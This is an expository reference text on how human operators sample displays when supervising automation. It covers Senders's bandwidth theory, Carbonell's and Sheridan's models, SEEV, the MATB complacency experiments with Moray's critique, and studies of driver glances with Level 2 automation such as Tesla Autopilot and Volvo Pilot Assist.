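The students looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the theory requires and at the fastest about half as often. Senders suggested that they were overloaded, that they forgot the slow dials' readings and had to check them again, and that they could see how fast the pointers moved. According to the fitted lines, people made about 3.1 looks a second with four dials but only 1.8 with six. The theoretical demand cannot explain this difference, because the bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both experiments. Having to remember six readings instead of four may have made the task harder.

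Both results came from groups of five people. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of the dials and pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold. The average rates of looking at each dial correlated almost perfectly with Senders's (r = 0.99), and the fitted line again had a slope of about 0.6.

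The students had practised for only 20 seconds, with a single dial. Senders had thought his theory applied only to experienced observers, who had learned each dial's bandwidth. Eisma and colleagues argue that people instead respond to what the pointers are doing at the moment, which they can partly see from the corner of the eye. Students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers, apparently whether the pointers were approaching the threshold or leaving it. An ideal observer would take direction into account, so movement itself probably drew some of the looks.

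The position of the dials also affected how often students looked at them. The slope of the fitted line was 1.00 with the fastest dials in the middle of the screen and 0.44 with them at the outer edges. Students looked at the slowest dial about twice as often in the second layout, although its bandwidth was the same.

The students did not look well enough to catch every crossing. They pressed the spacebar within half a second of a crossing for about 48 percent of crossings in their first video and 51 percent in their last. Some of these presses were probably lucky, since the six dials together produced about one crossing a second. The replication confirms that people look more at faster dials, but it does not show that they look as often as the task requires.

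Bandwidth may also explain an older finding. In 1950, Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landing approaches and took the number of fixations on an instrument as a sign of its importance. Moray suggested that the pilots might have looked at some instruments more often simply because their pointers moved faster. Fitts and colleagues had not recorded the readings, so nobody could check this.

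### Checking whether a reading is within limits

The 2W rule gives the looking rate for an operator who needs to know the reading at every moment. Most operators only need to know whether the reading is within acceptable limits. Checking this is what Senders and colleagues call check-reading, and the students in the dial experiments were doing it too. Senders and colleagues explain that the 1964 results still fitted the theory because all the pointers had swings of the same size and the same limits, so the best rate for check-reading was also proportional to bandwidth.

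In check-reading, the best time for the next look depends on the last reading, and timing looks this way is called conditional sampling. An observer who has just seen a pointer close to a limit should look again sooner than one who has seen it in the middle of its range. The observer should look when the probability that the reading is out of limits exceeds a threshold, which depends on how burdensome it is to look and how serious an unacceptable reading would be.

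Jaime Carbonell extended this idea to a whole instrument panel, where looking at one instrument means leaving the others unobserved. In his queueing model, the instruments are like customers waiting for a single server, and the operator always serves the one with the highest priority. In a simplified form, the priority of instrument i is the risk of not looking at it:

riskᵢ(t) = Cᵢ × Pᵢ(t)

Cᵢ is the loss if instrument i's reading goes beyond its limit, and Pᵢ(t) is the probability that it has done so, given the last reading and the time t since then. Looking at the instrument with the highest risk minimises the total risk from the others.

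Carbonell assumed that a reading drifts at random from where the pilot last saw it unless the pilot corrects it, so the standard deviation of the possible readings grows with the square root of time. Suppose the altimeter was 50 units from its limit at the last look and its standard deviation is 10 units after one second. After four seconds the standard deviation is 20 units, and the probability that the reading is beyond the limit is about 0.6 percent. A fuel gauge that starts equally far from its limit but drifts a tenth as fast takes 400 seconds to reach the same probability. But if a bad fuel reading is 100 times as serious, the gauge reaches the same risk (probability times seriousness) after only about 170 seconds. The model can therefore justify looking at an instrument that hardly changes, which the 2W rule cannot.

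Even an operator who follows Carbonell's rule perfectly will miss some events, because two instruments may need checking at the same time and the operator can look at only one. These misses become more common as looks take longer or instruments need checking more often.

In *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969) tested the model on three pilots who flew landing approaches in a simulator. They report that it gave an excellent approximation to how the pilots looked at the instruments. The simulator was a more realistic test than the dials because aircraft instruments are related to one another and the pilot's actions change their readings. But somebody has to assign a cost to each instrument in the model. If those costs are right, the model prescribes where to look next. A good fit to the pilots' eye movements shows that they behaved as if they had those costs,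 but it doesn't show that the costs were right.

### Balancing the cost of a look against fresh information

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer, asked in 1970 how long a supervisor should wait between looks. After each look, the supervisor sets the controls as well as the new information allows. The information then goes out of date and the settings become less suitable. If v(t) is the expected value per second of running the process t seconds after a look, and each look costs c, then looking every T seconds gives an average net value per second of

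(1/T) × (∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt − c)

The best interval T maximizes the average net value. At that interval, v(T) equals the average net value, so the supervisor should look again as soon as the current value of the process falls to its long-run net average.

A simple case shows how the balance works. Suppose that the expected squared error grows steadily after each look, so that the loss t seconds later is bt per second. The average cost per second of looking every T seconds is c/T + bT/2, which is lowest when

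T = √(2c/b)

If b is 2 percent of the penalty for a look, the best interval is 10 seconds. Quadrupling the penalty for a look doubles the interval to 20 seconds, while quadrupling the penalty for errors instead halves it to 5 seconds.

Sheridan's approach is purely prescriptive, and people do not always follow it. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, had people predict a randomly varying signal, choosing both when to sample it and what value to set. They were penalized for both the samples they took and their squared error. People tended to avoid long intervals even when the best strategy called for them, so they sampled too often. The students in the six-dial experiments likewise looked at the slowest dials more often than the 2W rule requires. Not every departure from an ideal rate therefore suggests complacency.

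### The SEEV model

The most widely used model of where operators look is SEEV, which stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Christopher Wickens and his collaborators introduced it in 2003. A common way of writing it is

P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) is the likelihood of looking at area A. The other capital letters are properties of the area, and the lower-case letters are weights that set how much each property matters.

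- **Salience (S)** is how much the area stands out, for example because something in it flashes or moves.
- **Effort (EF)** is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it, which makes a look less likely.
- **Expectancy (EX)** is how often something is likely to happen there. Bandwidth is one measure of it.
- **Value (V)** is how important it is to notice what happens there, or how costly it is to miss it.

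To predict an area's share of looks, researchers can score each property, often by ranking the areas, and divide the area's total by the sum for all areas. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the gauges score 1 for salience, 1 for effort, 2 for expectancy and 2 for value. Effort is subtracted, so their total is 4. If the other areas on the screen total 16, the gauges should get 20 percent of the looks. If more reliable automation reduces their expectancy score to 1, their share falls to about 16 percent.

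SEEV mainly describes behaviour, but its expectancy and value components are also prescriptive, because an ideal observer would look more often where events are likely and where missing them has serious consequences. This observer would not look at a display because it flashed unless the flash meant something, and would consider effort only to the extent that moving the eyes takes time. If salience and effort influence where people look more than this, the display's design may be drawing their attention away from what matters.

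Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe how the model guides the attention of simulated operators in MIDAS, NASA software for testing designs. According to Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, models of this kind can help designers narrow down the possible layouts of a workspace. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) developed a version called N-SEEV to predict when pilots will miss unexpected events that do not stand out.

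Experiments support the factors in the SEEV model, but the factors are hard to separate. In the dial replication, the fast dials had high expectancy and were also more salient because they moved more. Eisma and colleagues add that people may regard faster dials as more important, which would confound expectancy with value. SEEV also predicts how people divide their looks among displays but not how many looks are enough, so an operator can divide them in the ideal proportions and still look at every display too seldom.

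### A simple case for rare failures

None of these formulas directly gives the best sampling rate for automation that usually works. The pointers in the MATB waver constantly, and the 2W rule would base the rate on how fast they waver. More reliable software would not change that speed, so the rule would give the same rate whether the software corrects 56.25 or 87.5 percent of malfunctions.

The following derivation is this reference's own illustration of how reliability should affect looking. It makes five assumptions:

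- The operator looks at random moments, at an average rate of r looks per second.
- A failure stays visible for w seconds, and one look during that time is enough to catch it.
- Failures occur at an average rate of f per second.
- A missed failure costs L.
- Each look costs c, mainly because it takes the eyes off other tasks.

The probability that no look falls within the w seconds is e^(−rw), so the operator detects a share of failures equal to

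1 − e^(−rw)

The average cost per second is the cost of the looks plus the cost of the misses:

cr + fL e^(−rw)

Looking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when one more look costs exactly as much as it saves, which happens when c = fLw e^(−rw). Solving for r gives the best rate:

r = ln(fLw/c) / w, if fLw is greater than c

If fLw is no greater than c, the best rate is zero, because the expected benefit of even the first look would not outweigh its drawbacks.

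This example assumes that failures stay visible for ten seconds, as in the 1993 experiment, and that missing one is 100 times as bad as taking one look. In that experiment, there were two failures per ten-minute block at high reliability and seven at low reliability. If the software alternates between the two levels and the operator cannot tell which is in force, the operator has to plan for the average of 4.5 failures per block.

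| Failures per 10 minutes | Best average interval between looks | Share of failures caught | Failures missed per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 s | 70% | 0.6 |
| 4.5 | 5.0 s | 87% | 0.6 |
| 7 | 4.1 s | 91% | 0.6 |

The ideal operator looks at the more reliable software about half as often as at the less reliable software, and misses 30 percent of its failures, compared with 9 percent for the less reliable software. An experimenter who saw only these results might conclude that reliable automation had made the operator complacent, although the operator looked exactly as often as the costs justified.

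The last column shows why detection rates can mislead. At every reliability level in the table, the ideal operator misses the same number of failures per second, c/(Lw), but that number is a larger share of the total when failures are rare. If failures occur less than once every 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), the ideal operator stops looking and misses them all.

### When misses are costly or looks are free

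How often to look depends heavily on how much worse a missed failure is than a look. In an aircraft, a miss can be far more than 100 times as bad as a look, so never looking would be absurd. Each cell below gives the best average interval between looks and the share of failures caught.

| Cost of a miss, in looks | 2 failures per 10 minutes | 7 failures per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | never look, 0% | 11.8 s, 57% |
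| 100 | 8.3 s, 70% | 4.1 s, 91% |
| 1,000 | 2.9 s, 97% | 2.1 s, 99% |
| 10,000 | 1.7 s, 99.7% | 1.4 s, 99.9% |

As misses become more serious, reliability matters less. At a ratio of 10,000, the ideal operator catches nearly every failure at either reliability level, so a detection rate of 70 percent would be far too low. If looking at the display takes nothing away from other tasks, the operator should watch it continuously and catch every failure, however rare. The single-task condition of the 1993 experiment comes close to this, with nearly perfect detection.

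The assumption that looks come at random also matters. An operator who looked exactly every ten seconds would catch every ten-second failure. With two failures per block and a ratio of 100, the total cost would be less than half that of the best random looking. Ten seconds would also be this operator's best interval with seven failures per block, and reliability would not change it until failures became so rare that looking was no longer worthwhile.

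Senders and colleagues point out that someone watching several instruments could look at each one at perfectly regular intervals only in unusual cases, and people in the dial replication did not sample periodically. Most operators probably look at intervals somewhere between random and regular, so the random case may exaggerate how much an ideal operator should respond to reliability.

A look may also fail to reveal what is wrong, which can justify looking either more or less often. Suppose that each look during a failure has an independent 50 percent chance of revealing it, and that a miss again counts as much as 100 looks. With seven failures per block, the best interval between looks shortens from 4.1 to 2.8 seconds, because the operator needs more looks to be reasonably sure of catching a failure. With two failures, it lengthens from 8.3 to 9.8 seconds, because each look is now less likely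 to be worthwhile, and the operator catches only 40 percent of failures.

To apply any of this to an experiment, a researcher has to know how bad a miss is for the participants compared with a look. A look at the gauges is worse for participants told to focus on tracking, as in the 1993 experiment, than for those told that all tasks are equally important, as in the replication. But neither instruction specifies how many looks are as bad as one miss. With software that leaves two failures per block, someone who looks at random times, every five seconds on average, is looking more often than necessary if a miss is as bad as 100 looks, and not often enough if it is as bad as 1,000.

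## Do operators look less often than they should?

In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated an optimal sampling rate for the MATB and compared it with the eye movements from their replication. People whose software was always 87.5 percent reliable looked less often than that for about an hour. Whether they should have looked more often depends on how much a missed failure matters, and Bagheri and Jamieson assumed a value for that in their calculation.

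### Moray and Inagaki's argument

Moray set out his objection in 2000 with Toshiyuki Inagaki. They concluded that a missed failure cannot prove complacency, because even an operator who samples perfectly will miss some failures. A poor detection rate cannot prove it either, because a perfect sampler might have done no better. Operators are complacent only if they look less often than is optimal.

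In a 2003 paper, Moray distinguished three kinds of monitoring by how often the operator looks at a display. Complacent monitoring falls below the optimal rate, eutactic monitoring (some papers print "eutectic") matches it, and sceptical monitoring exceeds it. These categories don't depend on how many failures the operator catches. A pilot who hardly ever checks the autopilot is complacent even on a flight where it works perfectly, while a pilot who checks it at the optimal rate may still miss a failure. Sceptical monitoring is also a fault, because the extra looks take time away from other displays.

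Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation safety consultancy, quotes their view that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". This is a fair warning to accident investigators, although it does not follow from the argument about sampling, since someone could look too seldom at a well-designed display. The designer decides how long a failure stays visible and how plainly it shows, and the employer decides what else the operator has to do. Those decisions affect how many failures even a perfect sampler would miss, and an investigator who accepts "complacency" as the cause may never examine them.

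### A best looking rate for the MATB

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) is the most direct attempt to supply the missing optimum. It appeared in *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*, a conference volume from the International Federation for Information Processing.

Their model gives the operator one look per second to share among the gauges, the tracking task and the fuel tanks. Moray had earlier put the shortest practical look at half a second for experienced operators, and Bagheri and Jamieson doubled this because their participants had never used the MATB. If x, y and z are the looks per second at the gauges, the tracking task and the fuel tanks, then

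x + y + z ≤ 1

Each task has a cost between 0 (perfect performance) and 1 (complete failure). For the gauges, it is the share of automation failures that the operator misses. For tracking, it is the share of time that the aircraft spends outside its target area, and for fuel, the share of time that the level is outside its limits. The instructions had treated the three tasks as equally important, so the costs simply add up:

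total cost = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z)

Bagheri and Jamieson ran a pilot study to find out how each cost falls as the operator looks more often. Participants looked at one area in time with a metronome, which was set to three different rates for each task. For tracking, five people each worked for five minutes at each rate. For fuel, three people each did four ten-minute blocks, and their results varied widely because performance depended on how they used the pumps. Bagheri and Jamieson then fitted a smooth curve to the three points for each task. They made the curve flat at both ends, reasoning that a few looks are hardly better than none and that beyond a certain rate more looks add almost nothing.

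Minimising the total cost gives the best interval between looks at each area:

| Area | Software 87.5% reliable | Software 56.25% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 4.3 s | 4.4 s |
| Tracking | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Fuel tanks | 8.5 s | 8.5 s |

The software's reliability makes almost no difference. The tiny difference favours looking more often at the more reliable software and probably comes from fitting the curves separately.

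An interval of 4.3 seconds guarantees at least two looks at every ten-second failure. If one look were always enough, an operator could look once every ten seconds and use the saved looks for tracking. The pilot participants may therefore have looked at some failures without spotting them. The smooth curves, based on only three points, may also overstate how many failures people miss at slower rates.

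Nobody could have kept to this schedule, because it assumes that the operator never looks away from the screen. Participants often looked down at the keyboard to operate the controls. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore describe the optimum as a reference for comparing strategies, not as a goal. This weakens any diagnosis of complacency that depends on operators falling short of the optimum.

### How people compared with the optimum

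When the researchers put each person's looking rates into the model, three of the four groups had a significantly higher total cost than the optimum. The exception was one of the two groups whose software alternated between the reliability levels. People in every group tended to look too little at the tracking task, which Moray defines as complacency, and too much at the fuel tanks, which he defines as scepticism.

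The result for fuel may reflect the model more than the operators' behaviour. The model assumes that operators look at regular intervals, but a sensible operator checks the tanks more often when the level is near a limit. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge this and suggest that a model like Carbonell's, in which the next look depends on the last reading, might have been more suitable.

Group membership accounted for about 75 percent of the variation between people in the cost of monitoring the gauges (F(3,20) = 19.50), but the groups did not differ significantly in the cost of tracking or fuel management. The gauge cost was significantly above the optimum for the group with constant 87.5 percent reliability, but not for the two alternating groups. If we accept the model, the constant group was complacent about the gauges and the alternating groups were close to eutactic.

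Bagheri and Jamieson nevertheless concluded that their results count against complacency. As they had with the gaps between looks, they pointed to the constant group's improvement after the third block, which made its monitoring comparable to that of the other groups by the eighth. But Moray's definition does not require complacency to grow with experience. Under that definition, a person who looks too seldom at first is complacent during that time, even if they later improve.

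The trend is uncertain. Across all groups, the change in total cost from block to block was not quite significant (p = 0.09). The comparisons with the optimum also seem to treat each person's score in each block as independent, which makes them look more certain than they are. Judging from the reported statistics, the constant 87.5 percent group had only 46 of its 72 possible scores, and two of the other groups had 45 and 51. Since these groups lost similar amounts of data, the missing scores are more likely to have distorted the trend than to have distorted the difference between groups.

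### What a missed failure costs in the model

The model gives almost the same optimum for both reliability levels because it measures misses as a percentage. The penalty for missing every failure is 1, whether the software leaves two failures per block or seven, so the penalty for missing a single failure is 1/2 with the more reliable software and 1/7 with the less reliable software. By this measure, missing one failure out of two (50 percent) is worse than missing three out of seven (43 percent).

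Suppose instead that every missed failure does the same damage, L. With n failures per block, the cost of misses becomes

n × L × share missed

The number of failures now matters, because with two failures instead of seven, an extra look at the gauges prevents only two-sevenths as much damage, while an extra look at the tracking task is worth as much as before. The ideal operator should therefore move some looks from the gauges to tracking. This agrees with the simple case of rare failures, in which the ideal operator looks about half as often at the more reliable software. The size of the shift in the MATB would depend on how steep the cost curves are.

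Percentages do suit the experiment in one respect, because researchers report detection that way. Participants who expected to be judged by percentage would be right to look equally often at either kind of software. In an aircraft, however, a missed failure is no less serious because there were six others. For real operations, it is usually better to assume that every missed failure is equally serious, which would excuse at least part of the constant group's shortfall.

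The model also has no direct penalty for looking. An operator who looks at the gauges gives up only what they might have gained by looking at the tracking task or the fuel tanks. At the optimal rate, an operator looks at the gauges about 140 times per block, which is 70 looks per failure with the more reliable software and 20 with the less reliable software. Bagheri and Jamieson call the unrewarded looks "looking for nothing". They cite Jerison and Wing's 1963 argument that finding a signal reinforces the habit of looking. If that is right, reliable software could weaken the habit even when the optimal rate stays the same.

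This led them to ask whether anyone should automate the gauges at all. According to the model, an operator who checks them every 4.3 seconds could catch nearly all the malfunctions without help and still do almost perfectly on the other tasks. The software would save the operator some key presses but wouldn't reduce the need to check the gauges, and it would remove most of the events that make checking rewarding. That supports Moray and Inagaki's complaint about design.

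Bagheri and Jamieson also suggest that less reliable automation might be preferable because it would reward people for looking. That is harder to accept, because better monitoring does not necessarily mean fewer uncorrected faults. If nobody looks at the gauges, the more reliable software leaves two malfunctions per block uncorrected and the less reliable software leaves seven. An operator using the less reliable software would have to catch five of those seven (71 percent) just to match the more reliable software with no monitoring.

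### Same reliability, different detection

The replication seems to rule out the explanation that people with constant, reliable software looked less because they had fewer failures to find, in which case their behaviour might have been well calibrated rather than complacent. It compared blocks with 87.5 percent reliability, where everyone had two failures to find. People whose software was always that reliable caught significantly fewer than people whose software alternated in reliability (F(1,10) = 21.89, p below 0.001). Both groups should have done equally well if they had adjusted their looking to the number of failures in the block.

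However, people in the alternating groups may not have known which kind of block they were in, in which case they had to plan for the average of 4.5 failures. In the simple case where failures are rare, an ideal observer who plans for 4.5 catches 87 percent of the failures in the reliable blocks, compared with 70 percent for one who always expects two. We would therefore expect two groups of ideal observers with different experience to differ in detection even at equal reliability.

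By the same reasoning, in the blocks with 56.25 percent reliability, people whose software was always that unreliable should do slightly better than the alternating groups, because they would be looking often enough for seven failures instead of 4.5. But they did worse in 11 of the 12 blocks, although the overall difference was not significant (F(1,10) = 1.71). The predicted advantage is only about four percentage points, far too small to detect with groups of this size, so this is weak evidence against calibration.

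The 1993 experiment is much harder to reconcile with calibration. People with constant 56.25 percent reliability had more failures to find than the alternating group had on average, so they should have looked more and caught a larger share. But they did about as badly as people with constant 87.5 percent reliability, and far worse than the alternating group. The instruction to focus on tracking and fuel management does not explain this, because it gave every group a reason to look at the gauges less. The replication did not reproduce the poor result for constant low reliability, so the case against calibration rests largely on a finding that may depend on some detail of the 1993 procedure.

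Telling people in the alternating groups which reliability level is in force would help to settle the matter. Well-calibrated people would then look less in the reliable blocks, and their advantage over the constant group should disappear. If it persisted, the expected number of failures could not explain it, but something else might, such as the habit of finding failures in the other blocks. The experiment would also need to record gaze, since the alternating groups may have been better at recognising failures rather than looking more often.

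### Is complacency a folk concept?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey accept much of Moray's criticism. Under their definition, a missed failure is not enough to show complacency. They also define complacency by how people divide their attention when manual tasks compete with an automated one, which is closer to Moray's view than to the older idea of self-satisfaction. But unlike Moray, they require a visible effect on performance, so an operator who looks too rarely at a system that never fails is complacent by Moray's definition but not by theirs.

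A more radical criticism is that researchers should abandon the concept. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model and made three charges against such models:

- They replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea down into things that researchers can measure.
- No evidence can prove them wrong.
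- People apply them to situations that they were never meant to cover.

Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of human performance.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that such concepts can be disproved and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires. But they defended only situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They left out complacency, the critics' main example, so their reply does not directly answer the case against it.

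Moray's definition partly answers the first two charges. It compares how often a person looks with an optimal rate instead of referring to a state of mind, so evidence can show that the person looked often enough. This is roughly what Dekker and Hollnagel recommended. But under this definition, "complacency" means only "looking too seldom", with a hint of blame.

Farrell and Lewandowsky's *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a possible mechanism, using a computer model built from simple connected units that learn from experience. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, the difference between constant and variable reliability, and the effects of task complexity and of occasionally returning control to the operator. The complacency effect can therefore arise from ordinary learning, without any self-satisfaction. This does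 not prove that people learn in the same way, because different mechanisms can produce the same results.

The third charge has proved the most durable. Innes-Jones points out in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents* (2012) that experiments on monitoring automation give no grounds for calling a builder without a hard hat complacent. Accident investigators use the word just as loosely. According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 percent of the accidents and incidents it examined involving track workers since 2005. In a 2015 near miss, a team walked back along a line with trains still running because they had done so safely earlier that day. The team agreed that complacency was a factor, but they were not supervising automation or watching a display.

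Innes-Jones would rather describe such behaviour in terms of how people perceive risk and how much of it they tolerate. This gives investigators more specific questions to ask, but they still need a standard, because they can't say that someone underestimated a risk until they have worked out how large it was.

The critics have since widened their argument. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts a normative approach, which focuses on the individual's thinking, with one that studies how people and equipment make sense of a situation together. On the second approach, how often a person looks would be only part of the explanation for a missed failure. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, criticise designers for relying on an imagined worker who follows every rule but improvises when necessary, and then blaming real workers for not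 being "more perfect". They recall the irony, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983, that designers install automation because it does the job more reliably than a person, then ask a person to make sure it is working.

That is a good reason to doubt whether the monitoring job is sensible, but it does not show that operators look often enough. A designer who wants to improve the job still needs to know how much looking it requires.

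### Who should decide what a miss costs?

If passengers consider a missed failure much more harmful than the operator does, the same looking rate could be eutactic (optimal) by the operator's standard and complacent by the passengers'. Somebody therefore has to decide whose judgment of that harm to use when calculating the optimal rate.

Operators know best what else needs their attention while they check a display, but they are less reliable judges of how likely they are to miss a failure and how serious that would be. Innes-Jones describes reduced monitoring as a calculated decision, in which the operator weighs a lower workload against the risk of an automation failure. But people act on the risk they perceive, which tends to fall as they gain experience without accidents.

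Employers have the same weakness. Innes-Jones cites research by Dillon and Tinsley in which managers who had experienced a near miss saw less risk and made riskier decisions afterwards. Employers also benefit when operators take on extra work, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a missed failure.

The people a failure would harm therefore have the strongest claim to decide how serious it is. In aviation, a regulator would decide on behalf of passengers and people on the ground. Researchers can estimate how much checking the automation disrupts other tasks by measuring performance on those tasks when operators check more often, so the regulator should not simply guess. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking workers why their way of doing things makes sense to them, which could reveal demands that the regulator had overlooked.

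The employer is responsible for making the resulting rate achievable. Suppose that, based on the regulator's costs, the operator should take a one-second look at the gauges every two seconds, and the tracking task needs a one-second look every 1.5 seconds. Together these would take 117 percent of the operator's time. The operator would have to neglect one of them, and it would be a mistake to call that complacency. The employer would have to remove one of the tasks, or the designer would have to make failures easier to notice with fewer looks.

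## Where do drivers look when the car steers itself?

A failure on a MATB gauge appears in one known place, but when an automated car drifts out of its lane or its sensors miss a stopped lorry, the evidence is on the road, among the bends and traffic that the driver has to watch anyway. An icon on the instrument panel shows whether the automation is on, but usually not whether it is steering badly.

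Driving is closer to the MATB tracking task. Drivers must look at the road often to steer by hand, and automated steering removes that need. In Stasch and Mack's experiment, people looked at the tracking task about half as often once automation that never failed took it over. A similar drop in how often drivers look at the road would be more serious, because they also need to watch it for other hazards.

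Whether a driver is at fault for looking away depends on the car's level of automation, as classified by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise at all times, so a driver who reads a message is neglecting the job. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away to read a message but must take over when asked.

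### Level 2 drivers on real roads

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, had ten people commute in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy stretch of interstate. They told the drivers to use Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, as much as they felt comfortable with. They then coded the drivers' glances by hand from video. Drivers spent 74 percent of glance time on the road ahead and 13 percent on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, they made longer single glances and had longer maximum eyes-off-road times within a cluster of glances, where a driver looks away several times in quick succession.

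*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, a study of 19 drivers, similarly found that people looked away from the road for longer when the automation was active than when it was available but switched off.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando and colleagues (2021) examined 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off in ordinary motorway driving. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than without it, while glances at the road lasted about as long either way.

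With Autopilot on, drivers also made fewer off-road glances related to driving. Their most frequent and longest off-road glances were downwards or at the centre console and were unrelated to driving. Of these, 22 percent lasted more than two seconds.

The largest of these field studies found much less. For *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018), Russell, Blanco and colleagues lent ten cars of various makes to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both steering and speed automated. The researchers then coded short samples of video.

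| Automation in use | Samples with no other task | Eyes off the road during another task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 11.7% |
| Steering or speed | 38.0% | 11.2% |
| Both | 40.1% | 13.2% |

Drivers were, if anything, slightly less likely to be doing another task when both features were on. When they were doing one, they looked away a little more with both features on, but the difference was not significant after Russell and colleagues adjusted for traffic, weather, road type and differences between drivers. The most common other task was talking to a passenger, which requires little looking.

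Both results could be right. Suppose that once every ten minutes, a driver looks away for six seconds instead of one. The extra five seconds add only 0.8 percentage points to the share of time with eyes off the road, which would be hard to detect even with 120 drivers. Gaspar and Carney found their effect in these unusually long glances. The percentages are not comparable between studies, because researchers differ in what they count as off the road.

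### Why easy roads complicate the comparison

Drivers tend to switch the automation on when conditions are easy. In Russell and colleagues' data, the odds that drivers were using the features were about twice as high on controlled-access interstates as on business or industrial roads. The odds were about half as high in rain as in clear weather, and somewhat lower where dense traffic left little room to manoeuvre. People may look away more on easy roads even when they drive by hand.

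A made-up example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose drivers look away 25 percent of the time on easy roads and 15 percent on hard ones, whether or not the automation is on. If 80 percent of automated driving is on easy roads, but only 40 percent of manual driving is, then drivers look away 23 percent of the time with automation and 19 percent without it. A researcher who ignored the type of road would wrongly attribute the difference of four percentage points to the automation.

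Trip length can mislead in the same way. Drivers in the same study used at least one feature in 85 percent of samples from the longest trips and 71 percent from the shortest. They were also doing something besides driving in 78 percent of samples from the longest trips and 61 percent from the shortest, mainly because they talked to passengers more on the longest trips.

Gaspar and Carney reduced this problem by keeping to one stretch of road, but their drivers could still turn Autopilot off whenever traffic became difficult. Statistical adjustment also helps if the researchers have recorded the conditions that matter. A stronger design would have drivers switch the automation on and off at randomly chosen points along a fixed route. This would be less realistic, since drivers would sometimes have to use automation where they would normally avoid it.

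A driver about to switch Autopilot off has often seen a reason to, such as an exit or a slow lorry, and may already be watching the road more closely than usual. If so, Morando and colleagues' figures, taken around disengagements, understate how much drivers look away at other times. In the seconds after a disengagement, the driver may be changing lanes or checking that the system is off, so this period differs from ordinary manual driving.

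### Changes over several weeks

Drivers' behavior in their first hours with an automated car may be a poor guide to their later habits. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues followed 29 people who each spent four weeks driving a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. They coded what they call visual-manual activity, which includes handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming and other things that occupy the hands and usually the eyes. They did not code gaze. The table shows the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent on these activities, as reported in the preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (2024).

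| Group and weeks | Driving by hand | With Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B seem to have started cautiously and then relaxed. They did other things while using Pilot Assist more than three times as much in the second fortnight as in the first. Group C did other things for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist from the start.

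The hours in the last column are a reason to treat these percentages with caution. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about 36 minutes in the second fortnight, so the 24.7 percent represents about nine minutes of activity, and a few long episodes could account for most of it. Only two of the table's six comparisons between Pilot Assist and driving by hand were statistically significant (group B in weeks 3–4 and group C in weeks 1–2). All three groups also used Pilot Assist less in the second fortnight. If the drivers who stopped using it were the cautious ones, the average would rise even if nobody changed their behaviour.

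It is hard to say why group C was different. Volvo dealers updated the software between the groups, and the second update made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. Group C also drove more than twice as many hours on motorways as either of the other groups, and its training stressed the system's benefits, while theirs stressed its limits. Reagan and colleagues suggest that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have led group C to relax sooner.

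Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who were new to partial automation during a month with Autopilot. As the month went on, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. But the researchers analysed only the periods around the car's reminders to pay attention, which are not typical driving.

The AAA Foundation's *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* used a different measure, the detection response task. Drivers respond to a simple, repeated signal, and slower responses suggest that driving takes up more of their attention. Level 2 driving initially seemed to demand more attention than manual driving. After six to eight weeks of practice, it demanded less than it had at first, at least on easy roads. New users may therefore watch an unfamiliar system closely,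 and a short study of them could miss a later decline in attention.

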